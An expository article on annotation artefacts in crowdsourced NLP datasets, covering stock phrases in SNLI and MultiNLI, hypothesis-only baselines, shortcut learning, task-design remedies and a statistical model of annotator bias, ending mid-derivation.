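# Annotation artefacts in crowdsourced labels: repeated phrasing, spurious correlations and synonym randomisation

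## What is an annotation artefact?

An annotation artefact is a pattern in a dataset that results from how its annotators worked and lets a program predict the correct answer without doing the intended task. A common kind is the stock phrase, a word or expression that annotators reuse far more often than the task requires. If a stock phrase occurs mostly with one answer, a program that only looks for the phrase will score well. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) applied the name to patterns in two large collections of English sentence pairs, and most later work on the subject builds on it.

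These datasets are used for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that pair an input, such as a sentence, with a label, the answer the model should give. Researchers train the model on some of the examples and test it on others. The same workers usually produce both sets under the same instructions, so an artefact in the training data normally appears in the test data too, where it raises the model's score.

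### Choosing labels and writing text

Much of this material comes from crowdsourcing, in which a researcher splits a job into small tasks and offers them online to paid workers, most of them without specialist training. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes how machine learning researchers came to dismiss skilled annotation as slow and expensive, and turned to crowdworkers and text from the web. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a well-known marketplace, opened in 2005 and paid a few cents a task for jobs such as labelling data or transcribing audio, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon shut it permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people for similar work.

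A small number of annotators can produce a large dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that 380 annotators wrote the 402,517 examples in one part of MultiNLI, a widely used language dataset. That is an average of more than a thousand examples each, and the most productive annotators wrote far more, so one person's verbal habits can affect the wording of thousands of examples.

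In some annotation projects, the researcher supplies the text and the worker chooses a label from a list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In others, the researcher supplies the label and the worker writes text to fit it. Most stock-phrase artefacts come from the second kind of project, because the worker knows the label when choosing the words, and any habit that goes with that label ends up in the text. Workers who only choose labels can make mistakes or show bias, but they don't change the wording.

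### The woman selling bamboo sticks

Researchers have studied these artefacts most closely in natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relationship between them. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and neutral if the hypothesis might be true or false.

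*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 such pairs. Its premises are mostly photo captions from an existing collection. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

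One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The woman and the two men make three, so the sentence is certainly true. Its vagueness gives away the label. "At least" makes the count less exact and "people" leaves out their sex, and making a true sentence vaguer is a safe way to write another true one. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment throughout SNLI for the same reason.

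The neutral hypothesis is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The purpose clause at the end adds a plausible motive that the premise neither confirms nor rules out. Gururangan and colleagues found that "because" and modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" are also associated with the neutral label.

For contradiction, the worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Someone selling sticks takes money for them, so the worker could write a false sentence with little effort by denying this. The word "not" gives away the label, and other negations do the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the word pair "nobody is" occurs in SNLI only with the contradiction label.

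A reader can make a good guess at all three labels without seeing the premise. A simple text classifier given only the hypotheses labelled about two-thirds of SNLI correctly, while always guessing the most common label would get about one-third right.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. The classifier beat guessing the most common label by the widest margin on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose workers wrote hypotheses to fit a label. It did no better than guessing the most common label on three of the five datasets whose workers only judged finished pairs. Poliak and colleagues decline to name the method of construction as the cause, and they have some reason to, because the classifier also gained 21 percentage points on a dataset whose hypotheses came from automatic templates.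 Writing to fit a label produces many artefacts, but other methods of construction leave patterns too.

### From a pattern in the data to a rule in a model

Each of the three bamboo hypotheses is a correct example of its label, and a careful checker would pass all of them. An artefact is a fault in the distribution of the examples and, as Gururangan and colleagues note, does not make any particular example incorrect.

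A simple proportion makes the fault visible. For a word w and a label l, the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label is

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the labels are about equally common, and a word that carried no information would appear with each label about a third of the time. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) examined a portion of SNLI in which "Nobody" occurred 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions. Every one of those contradictions may be labelled correctly, but the word is still a problem because so few entailed and neutral hypotheses contain it.

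The usual quality control misses artefacts because it checks one example at a time. Bowman and colleagues had about 30 trusted workers relabel about 57,000 SNLI pairs. The majority label matched the original writer's label in 91% of cases, which is good evidence that the labels are right but not that the dataset is free of artefacts.

An artefact is one source of spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and a label that holds in the dataset but is not part of the intended task. Spurious correlations can also arise independently of annotators. For example, photographs of cows usually show grass, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. It is harder to decide which correlations are spurious when the features are words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021),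 in *Competency Problems*, count even the link between "amazing" and a favourable film review as spurious, because the word also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences.

Artefacts and spurious correlations are properties of data, whereas a shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns in training and that uses a spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around.

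Reliance is the degree to which a trained model's output depends on an artefact. If a classifier can guess labels from hypotheses alone, the dataset contains artefacts, but a model that sees both sentences may not rely on them, because it also has the premise, which is better evidence. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on the language model RoBERTa after training it on SNLI. They picked examples likely to contain artefacts and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and been wrong every time. RoBERTa gave the new label in roughly 73% of the 300 SNLI cases, but in only 42% of those where a neutral pair had become an entailment.

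Other results are less reassuring. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that BERT, an earlier model of the same family, lost more than 30 points of accuracy on SNLI pairs with rewritten premises. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets than Srikanth and Rudinger, and concluded that reliance on partial inputs varies with both task and dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger sensibly propose treating a strong hypothesis-only score as a warning that the full model might be ignoring the premise.

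### Three ways to rewrite an example

Several proposed remedies for stock phrases rewrite the text. They differ in how much of the sentence they change and in what happens to the label. The bamboo contradiction can illustrate these differences.

Synonym randomisation replaces a word or phrase with one drawn at random from its synonym group, a set of expressions treated as interchangeable, and keeps the label. For example, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" might become "A woman is not accepting cash for any of her sticks", and the label would still be contradiction. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, used a version of this as one of four simple operations to enlarge small training sets, not to remove artefacts. Their program picks words at random, skipping very common ones such as "the", and replaces each with a randomly chosen synonym. In their example, "the back roads of life"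 becomes "the backward road of life", which shows that words in the same synonym group are not always interchangeable in a given sentence.

Paraphrase augmentation rewords whole sentences while keeping their meaning and label. Researchers add the rewordings to the dataset or replace the originals with them. The bamboo sentence could become "The woman accepts no payment for her sticks." *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) explains that paraphrasing can change the grammar as well as the vocabulary, so a model is less likely to overfit to particular turns of phrase. Language models now do most of the rewording, and researchers can combine it with synonym replacement. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) had a model paraphrase survey questions and then varied the words within the paraphrases, producing 25 new versions of each question. A second model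 checked that the original answer options still fitted, because a rewording that looks faithful can make an old answer invalid.

A label-changing edit, also called a counterfactual edit, is a small alteration that makes a different label correct. If the premise is edited so that the woman is giving her sticks away instead of selling them, the unchanged hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of them becomes an entailment. The dataset then has another example in which "not" appears with a label other than contradiction. Editors can also change the hypothesis and leave the premise alone. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowdworkers to make both kinds of edit. In one of their examples, the premise is about an older man with glasses, so "The man has no glasses" is a contradiction and "The man wears glasses" is an entailment.

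### Why artefacts matter

Artefacts make test scores overstate ability. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, which they called Easy, and those it got wrong, which they called Hard. The best of three leading NLI models of the time scored 86.5% on the whole set, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. Some of that gap may arise because examples without obvious clues may also require more difficult inferences. Even so, a good deal of the overall score came from examples that a program could solve without reading the premise.

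A model that relies on an artefact also fails where the phrase no longer correlates with the label, and ordinary test data don't reveal this failure. Any shortcut carries the same risk. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

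Recent benchmarks also contain annotation artefacts. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and its current version offers one true and one false answer to each question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The number of negations contributed most to this accuracy. Namjoo and colleagues caution that a negative answer is often the natural one because the questions concern popular misconceptions.

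The problem persists when language models write the examples instead of people. Proebsting and Poliak gave several models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of the contradictions it wrote.

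## Why do annotators repeat the same phrases, and can task design prevent it?

Workers who write text to fit a label probably repeat themselves mainly to save effort. An SNLI worker had to write a true, a possible and a false caption for each premise, and a method that worked for one premise usually worked for the next. Gururangan and colleagues inferred the most common methods from the words that occur unusually often with each label in SNLI and in MultiNLI, which takes its premises from many kinds of text instead of photo captions.

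| Label | Method | Typical words in SNLI | Typical words in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Make the premise more general | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | some, yes, something, sometimes, various |
| Neutral | Add a detail, motive or cause | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many |
| Contradiction | Deny the premise or name an incompatible activity | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | no, never, nothing |

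The words that annotators repeat in SNLI fit the photo captions they worked from. "Instrument" is a safe replacement for "guitar", "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is probably common because so many captions describe dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reports the same methods in SNLI's word pairs, where "going to", "waiting for" and "practicing for" point to the neutral label. Captions seldom give people's intentions, so a guess about those intentions is usually neither certain nor impossible.

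These methods also affect sentence length. An easy way to write an entailment is to delete words from the premise, and 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A neutral hypothesis needs an added detail, which makes it longer. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Length is a weaker clue to the label in MultiNLI.

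None of the words in the table occurs in more than 8% of the hypotheses with its label. A classifier that labels two-thirds of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone must therefore combine many small clues, so banning a handful of words is unlikely to stop it.

### Mental shortcuts

Gururangan and colleagues worked from finished sentences, so they could only suggest that workers were saving effort. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied the workers themselves. They had 73 people on Mechanical Turk write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. The instructions asked for hard questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone, and the software recorded each worker's time and keystrokes.

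Malaviya and colleagues used these records and the questions to calculate several signs of cognitive heuristics, the mental shortcuts that people use to decide quickly. The signs included spending little time on a question, writing very little, listing the correct answer first, taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage, copying from the passage, and reusing wording from one question to the next. To check whether the signs reflected a general tendency, the researchers gave the workers cognitive reflection tests, which pose problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Forty-nine workers completed them. The signs correlated moderately with the test results, and a score that combined all the signs correlated most strongly.

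Workers who took more shortcuts wrote questions that were easier to answer without the full input. Malaviya and colleagues tested three models, one without the passage, one without the question and one with only the passage's first and last sentences. The models answered 42%, 59% and 56% of all the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and did better on questions from the workers who used shortcuts most. The link was weak for time and effort and stronger for copying, reused wording and the position of the answer, so a worker who takes longer doesn't necessarily write questions with fewer clues.

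The choice of workers also affected how well a model answered other people's questions. A model trained on questions from the third of workers with the highest combined score got 83.4% of the remaining questions right, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. Results were also worse when workers were selected by any one of five of the six individual signs. The exception was reused wording, the sign closest to a stock phrase, which made almost no difference. The study is good evidence that shortcuts lower the quality of a dataset, but it doesn't show that repetition alone harms a model trained on a worker's questions.

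Malaviya and colleagues also looked at whether passage length or the number of questions a worker had already written encouraged shortcuts. Neither made much difference. This suggests that the tendency to take shortcuts depends more on the worker than on the passage or tiredness, although the researchers asked workers to stop after about 32 questions, which may be too few to tire anyone.

### Examples in the instructions

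Some of the repeated phrases came from the researchers' own examples. SNLI's instructions illustrated the task with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral sentence was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch." "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" became a sign of the neutral label. Annotators also reused "couch", which Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted 477 times in the hypotheses for a third of SNLI's premises, with 81% of those uses in contradictions.

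Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but SNLI has no comparison group that worked without it. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) provided such a comparison for two other datasets in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. They first examined the instructions for 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, and found the most common word pattern in each set of sample questions. On average, 73% of the sample questions shared this pattern, and so did about 61% of the examples that workers then wrote. In Quoref, a dataset that tests whether a model can work out who or what a passage refers to, variants of "What is the name" made up 36% of the sample questions and 57% of the training questions.

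The averages probably overstate the influence of the instructions, because several of the patterns are as general as "what" followed by an auxiliary verb, which is common in English questions anyway. Parmar and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions from the instructions for Quoref and for MC-TACO, a dataset about time, with and without the sample questions. "How long" appeared in 68% of their questions about the duration of events when they saw samples and 38% when they did not. For "What is the name", the shares were 32% and 8%. Ten people is a small sample, but the differences are large and appear in both tasks.

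Many of these patterns are stock phrases but not annotation artefacts in the strict sense. From "What is the name", a model can infer that the answer is a name, but not which one. The harm is that they make the data less varied. When Parmar and colleagues trained the language model T5 only on questions that contained the dominant patterns, it scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on similar questions and 42.2 on others. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap to 4 points, and using a larger version of T5 narrowed it to 1.4. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of varied examples, but they did not test this.

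### Personal habits and shared habits

A worker may also use phrases that other workers don't. Geva and colleagues looked for such habits in MultiNLI and in two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (written by 84 workers) and CommonsenseQA (written by 132). Adding the writer's identity to each example raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The gain of 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant.

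BERT could also recognise some writers from their text. Geva and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of a writer's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to that writer. The scores for the five most productive writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 in CommonsenseQA and were below 0.5 in MultiNLI.

A model that learns its writers' habits should do worse on questions from new writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on questions from workers absent from the training data was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. To test whether those workers had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers in each dataset and, one writer at a time, moved 10% to 30% of the writer's questions into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions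 rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets. A few examples would not have helped this much if the questions were hard for other reasons, so the model was probably learning how the writer wrote.

The same step made little difference in MultiNLI. Its workers are hard to tell apart, yet a classifier can guess many of its labels from the hypotheses alone, so most of its artefacts must come from habits that the workers share. Recruiting more people would dilute personal habits but not shared ones. SNLI's labels are easier to guess than MultiNLI's, even though SNLI had about 2,500 workers and MultiNLI fewer than 400. Geva and colleagues recommend using different workers for the training and test sets, which would expose personal habits, but habits that nearly everyone shares would still appear in both sets.

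### Language models as writers

Replacing the workers with language models makes the repetition worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, and collected hypotheses for a third of the premises. They trained BERT to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. BERT was right for 86% of Mistral's hypotheses, 91% of Llama's and 96% of GPT-4's, compared with 72% of the SNLI workers'. A simpler classifier that looked for only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

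Proebsting and Poliak found that the models used the workers' methods with less variety. "There" appeared 16,707 times in Mistral's hypotheses, 99% of them in entailments. Llama wrote "Someone" 4,092 times, almost always in neutral sentences. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 produced its stock contradiction, "Two women are swimming in a pool." A BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses correctly labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, a higher share than it did for the workers' own.

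The examples in the instructions influenced the models too. The sample entailment began with "There", and the sample neutral sentence supplied "someone" and "catch", which both signalled the neutral label in Llama's data. Careless labelling does not explain the high scores, because when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs, they agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI.

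Newer models still reproduce these patterns but can avoid the best-known ones when instructed to. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for recent sentences from Wikipedia. When the models received MultiNLI's instructions and sample pairs, 39% of their contradictions contained a negation, and a hypothesis-only classifier labelled 65.5% of the items correctly. When the instructions ruled out negation in contradictions and other familiar clues, the negations disappeared and the classifier's accuracy fell to 41.9%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

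This result is promising, but the test was small, with 168 items in the first style and 148 in the second. The classifier had learned its clues from MultiNLI, so it might not detect new clues that replaced the old ones. For example, the hypotheses without the familiar clues were longer.

A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead. *SEA-NLI* (2026) tested two language models on only the hypotheses from its dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Their F1 scores were 0.21 to 0.29, compared with about 0.33 for guessing, and *SEA-NLI* concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. However, a model that gives the same answer to nearly every item also scores below 0.33, whether or not the hypotheses contain clues.

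### Asking for more variety

Researchers have also tried to prevent artefacts while people are writing. For *OCNLI*, a dataset of about 56,000 Chinese sentence pairs, Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) hired 145 university students of Chinese or other languages and made sure that nobody wrote an excessive share. For part of the dataset, the students followed MultiNLI's procedure and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the rest, they wrote three per label, which Hu and colleagues hoped would push them beyond the easiest method.

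The request for three hypotheses backfired, producing more clues to the label than MultiNLI's procedure did. The Chinese word for "no" stood out as a clue to contradiction. Hu and colleagues then told students that they wanted varied sentences and contradictions without negation, and promised a bonus for good work. Even so, 198 of the 212 uses of "any" in the data written under these instructions were in contradictions.

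A stricter rule allowed negation in only one of the three contradictions for each premise, and students who broke it earned less. Negation was then no longer among the strongest clues, but "only" replaced it. One Chinese word for "only" occurred 216 times in this part of the data, 179 of them in contradictions. A writer can use "only" to contradict a premise about two people without negation, by saying that only one is present.

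Hu and colleagues took all their test pairs from the parts of the dataset where students had received encouragement or the limit on negation. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses still labelled 65% of them correctly, compared with 38% for always choosing the most common label. It did at least as well on the students' third hypotheses as on their first, so the later hypotheses were no less predictable.

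The changes did make the full task harder for a model trained on a Chinese translation of MultiNLI. Its accuracy was 78.9% on pairs from the original procedure and 70.8% on pairs with limited negation. The model had probably learned from MultiNLI to use negation as a clue, so some of the drop may come from losing that clue rather than from needing deeper reasoning.

### Forbidding words

Annotators may replace banned words with substitutes that a fixed list doesn't cover, such as "only". Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, therefore updated their list as the data arrived. Mechanical Turk workers wrote hypotheses in five weekly rounds of about 3,500 each. A baseline group kept the same instructions throughout. For a second group, linguists examined the sentences after every round and banned words that had become too closely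 linked to a label. By the fifth round, the banned words for contradictions included "never", "not", "only" and "all".

The linguists also offered an extra 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis without reusing any noun, verb, adjective or adverb from the premise. A third group had the same bans and challenges and could also consult the linguists in a chatroom.

These measures slowed the growth of artefacts but did not stop it. A hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy rose in all three groups as the training data grew, but less in the linguists' groups. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and accuracy stayed above chance in every group. Models given both sentences scored about 5 points lower on data from the linguists' groups. Some of this gap may come from less certain labels, since checkers confirmed 94% of labels in the baseline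 group and 90% to 91% in the others.

Models trained on the linguists' data did no better on other NLI datasets. Parrish and colleagues tested them on a part of MultiNLI drawn from different kinds of text, and on Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. The only improvement was on some examples designed to catch models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. This is disappointing because a main reason for removing artefacts is to produce models that work on new data. Each group supplied only about 15,000 training examples, which may be too few to show a benefit, but Parrish and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of NLI writing procedures that also found no clear improvement.

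Expert help took 10 to 12 hours a week and raised the cost of each example by 31%. Adding the chatroom brought the increase to 59% but had no measurable effect on the data. Workers attempted only 29% of the optional challenges, or 21% in the group with the chatroom. More than half said they would have tried more for better pay, so larger bonuses might have produced a stronger result.

### Requiring words

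Banning a word can also create a new artefact. If workers never write "no" in a contradiction, the word appears only in entailments and neutral sentences, and a model can learn that it rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting contradictions that contain "no" from a finished dataset can have the same effect. A better way to break the link between a word and a label is to make the word occur with the other labels too.

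Han, Kim and Oh (2020) tested this idea in *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*. Their abstract describes a rule against using certain words, but in the experiment workers had to include a particular word. The program chose one that earlier workers had seldom used with the same label. Fifteen people wrote 45 hypotheses each with a required word, 15 wrote without one, and 15 could choose from five words.

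Han and colleagues measured artefacts by how far a hypothesis-only classifier exceeded random guessing. The margin was 18.9 percentage points when no word was required, 9.7 when one was, and 11.1 when workers had a choice. Requiring a word also changed how workers used negation. Han (2021), in a master's thesis of the same title, describes workers who received a word unrelated to the premise and wrote a true sentence by saying that the thing it named was not there. Such sentences put "not" into entailments, where SNLI has too little negation, although a worker who always does this is still repeating a formula.

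Han also changed the instructions, replacing SNLI's sample sentences with plainer ones about a man called John to discourage workers from copying words such as "animals" and "outdoors". Even so, the classifier's lead was larger on the sentences without a required word than on an equally small sample of SNLI, where it was 14.0 points. This doesn't prove that the new examples failed, because with only 15 premises and 15 workers, one person's habits could affect the result much more than in SNLI.

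The required word made the job much harder. Average working time rose from under 24 minutes to more than 53 with a single required word, and to about 38 when workers could choose from five words. Four of the 15 workers with a single required word said that a sentence sometimes seemed impossible to write. Pay rose only from $5 to $6, so average hourly earnings in the single-word group fell from $12.57 to $6.76.

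The labels also became less reliable. Han had other people check each pair, and the share on which a majority confirmed the writer's label fell from 88% to 80%. Entailments were affected most. Each group set out to write 225 of them, but the majority judged only 153 pairs to be entailments in the group with the rule, compared with 210 in the group without it. Some of the reduction in artefacts may therefore come from sentences that no longer clearly fit their intended label.

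Requiring annotators to use particular words also does little to change their habits of grammar and content. A classifier trained on the unrestricted hypotheses still beat guessing by 7.6 points on those with a required word, so the two groups still shared some clues.

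## When is a link between a phrase and a label spurious?

Banning or requiring a word makes sense only if its link to a label should not exist. "Couch" is a clear enough case, because it has nothing to do with contradiction. "Not" and "amazing" are less clear, because denying a premise is a real way of contradicting it and film reviewers mostly use "amazing" as praise. Researchers disagree about such words, so they would randomise very different lists of phrases.

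### The strict answer

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. For every word x, p(y | x) is then 0.5 with two labels and one third with NLI's three. They argue that understanding language is a competency problem, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

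Gardner and colleagues reason that meaning comes from how words combine, so a competent reader doesn't judge a review by "amazing" alone. The correlation between "amazing" and praise reflects how often reviewers use the word that way. They accept that a program meant only to sort reviews accurately should use this correlation. They object to such correlations in datasets meant to test or teach understanding, because a program can do well on them without working out how the words fit together.

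### A model of annotator bias

Real datasets don't meet this standard, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. In the model, an annotator draws examples from an unbiased source, in which every word is equally common with both labels. If an example contains the word x but has the label that the annotator doesn't associate with x, the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws again. Every example that isn't rejected goes into the dataset.

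Suppose the annotator draws 200 reviews containing "amazing", 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable. All the favourable ones go in, but on average only 100(1 − r) of the unfavourable ones do. The favourable share is therefore

p(y | x) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

Drawing again after a rejection doesn't change this share, because the replacements come from the same source and pass through the same filter. The full derivation takes them into account. Let f be the share of the source's examples that contain x, and let a be the probability that an accepted example contains x and has the favoured label. The first draw is of this kind with probability f/2. With probability fr/2, the annotator rejects the first draw and starts again, so

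a = f/2 + (fr/2)a, which gives a = f / (2 − fr).

The same method gives (2f − fr) / (2 − fr) as the probability that an accepted example contains x with either label. Dividing the first result by the second cancels f and leaves 1 / (2 − r), so the bias does not depend on how common the word is.

An annotator who never rejects anything (r = 0) produces an even split. If r is 0.5, 67% of the reviews containing "amazing" are favourable, and if r is 0.04, about 51% are. With three labels, if the annotator rejects each of the two disfavoured labels with probability r, the favoured label's share is 1 / (3 − 2r). For "nobody", 93% of uses are in contradictions, which would correspond to an r of about 0.96.

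Gardner and colleagues use rejection sampling to approximate the result of many kinds of bias, which is enough for their argument. They don't offer it as a theory of how annotators think, and SNLI's workers wrote their sentences rather than drawing them from an existing source.

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias, because 1 / (2 − r) does not depend on the number of examples. A larger sample only brings the measured share closer to this biased value. If n examples contain the word, the standard deviation of the measured share is √(1 − r) / ((2 − r)√n). For r = 0.04, the bias is about 1 percentage point. With 100 examples, the standard deviation is 5 points, which is too large to reveal the bias. It falls to half a point with 10,000 examples and a twentieth of a point with a million, at which point the bias is clear.

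Larger datasets show more artefacts even if their annotators are no more biased. Gardner and colleagues applied a statistical test to SNLI and found far more words with a detectable link to a label in the full dataset than in a random sample about a quarter of its size. The words with the strongest evidence included "for" and "to", which favour the neutral label, and "there", which favours entailment.

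A detectable link may still be too weak to matter, so Gardner and colleagues also checked whether a model had learned such links. They trained the language model ALBERT on SNLI, then gave it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical evidence of a link to that label against the 50 with the weakest. The probability ALBERT assigned to the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

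### Why models learn simple features

Training changes a model's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct labels. The gradient determines the size and direction of each step, and examples contribute more to it when the model's predictions for them are worse. A word that is frequent and predicts the label affects many examples in the same way, so the model learns to use it early. Those examples then contribute little to later steps, even if they also contain better evidence that the model hasn't learned to use.

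Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and proved that it occurs in a simplified network. Every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain a second, although either feature is enough to identify the class. Suppose the second feature occurs in a tenth of the examples, and training stops when the network assigns 99% probability to the correct class of every example. If an example contains only the second feature, the network then assigns at most 61% probability to the correct class, compared with 50% for a random guess.

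One experiment trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat pictures. The network classified every test picture correctly when the test set had the same changes, but only 43.2% of unaltered pictures. The animals' shapes and whiskers were still visible in the training pictures, but the network had learned to use only the brightness.

Training for longer may not stop a network from relying on one feature and neglecting another. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network that had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly in horizontal position, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a small shift made the horizontal position sufficient, the network used only that. Neither longer training nor several standard methods against overfitting changed this.

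Simplicity seems to matter as well as frequency. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) paired pictures so that a handwritten zero always appeared above a car and a handwritten one always appeared above a truck. A network could have used the digit, the vehicle or both to classify the pairs. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, the network could no longer classify them, while shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference. In experiments with artificial data, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time rather than on more complex ones that were always right.

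Although both parts appeared in every picture, frequency may still have played a role. Handwritten zeros look much more alike than cars do, so the pixel patterns of a zero recur more often. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks are really biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that such patterns also tend to be simple. The distinction hardly matters for stock phrases, because they are both frequent and simple.

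Language models also learn simpler patterns first. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ordinary text. It first learned relationships among a few tokens, and it kept learning relationships among larger groups after its progress on the simple ones had stopped. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) reports that models trained for language understanding concentrate on the most common words and pick up shortcuts very early in training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found shortcuts in three newer language models that already followed instructions and were then trained further.

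A model may nevertheless stop relying on a shortcut if the data contain enough exceptions to it. The brightness cue in the cat and dog pictures had no exceptions, whereas 7% of the SNLI hypotheses with "Nobody" are not contradictions. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a model has learned a shortcut, the exceptions make up more of the remaining gradient, and a capable model can then learn from them.

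Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a model should switch. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the data, which has two parts: the bits needed to describe the rule, and the extra bits needed to correct its errors. For a rule of complexity L that costs D extra bits per example, the total for N examples is

L + N × D.

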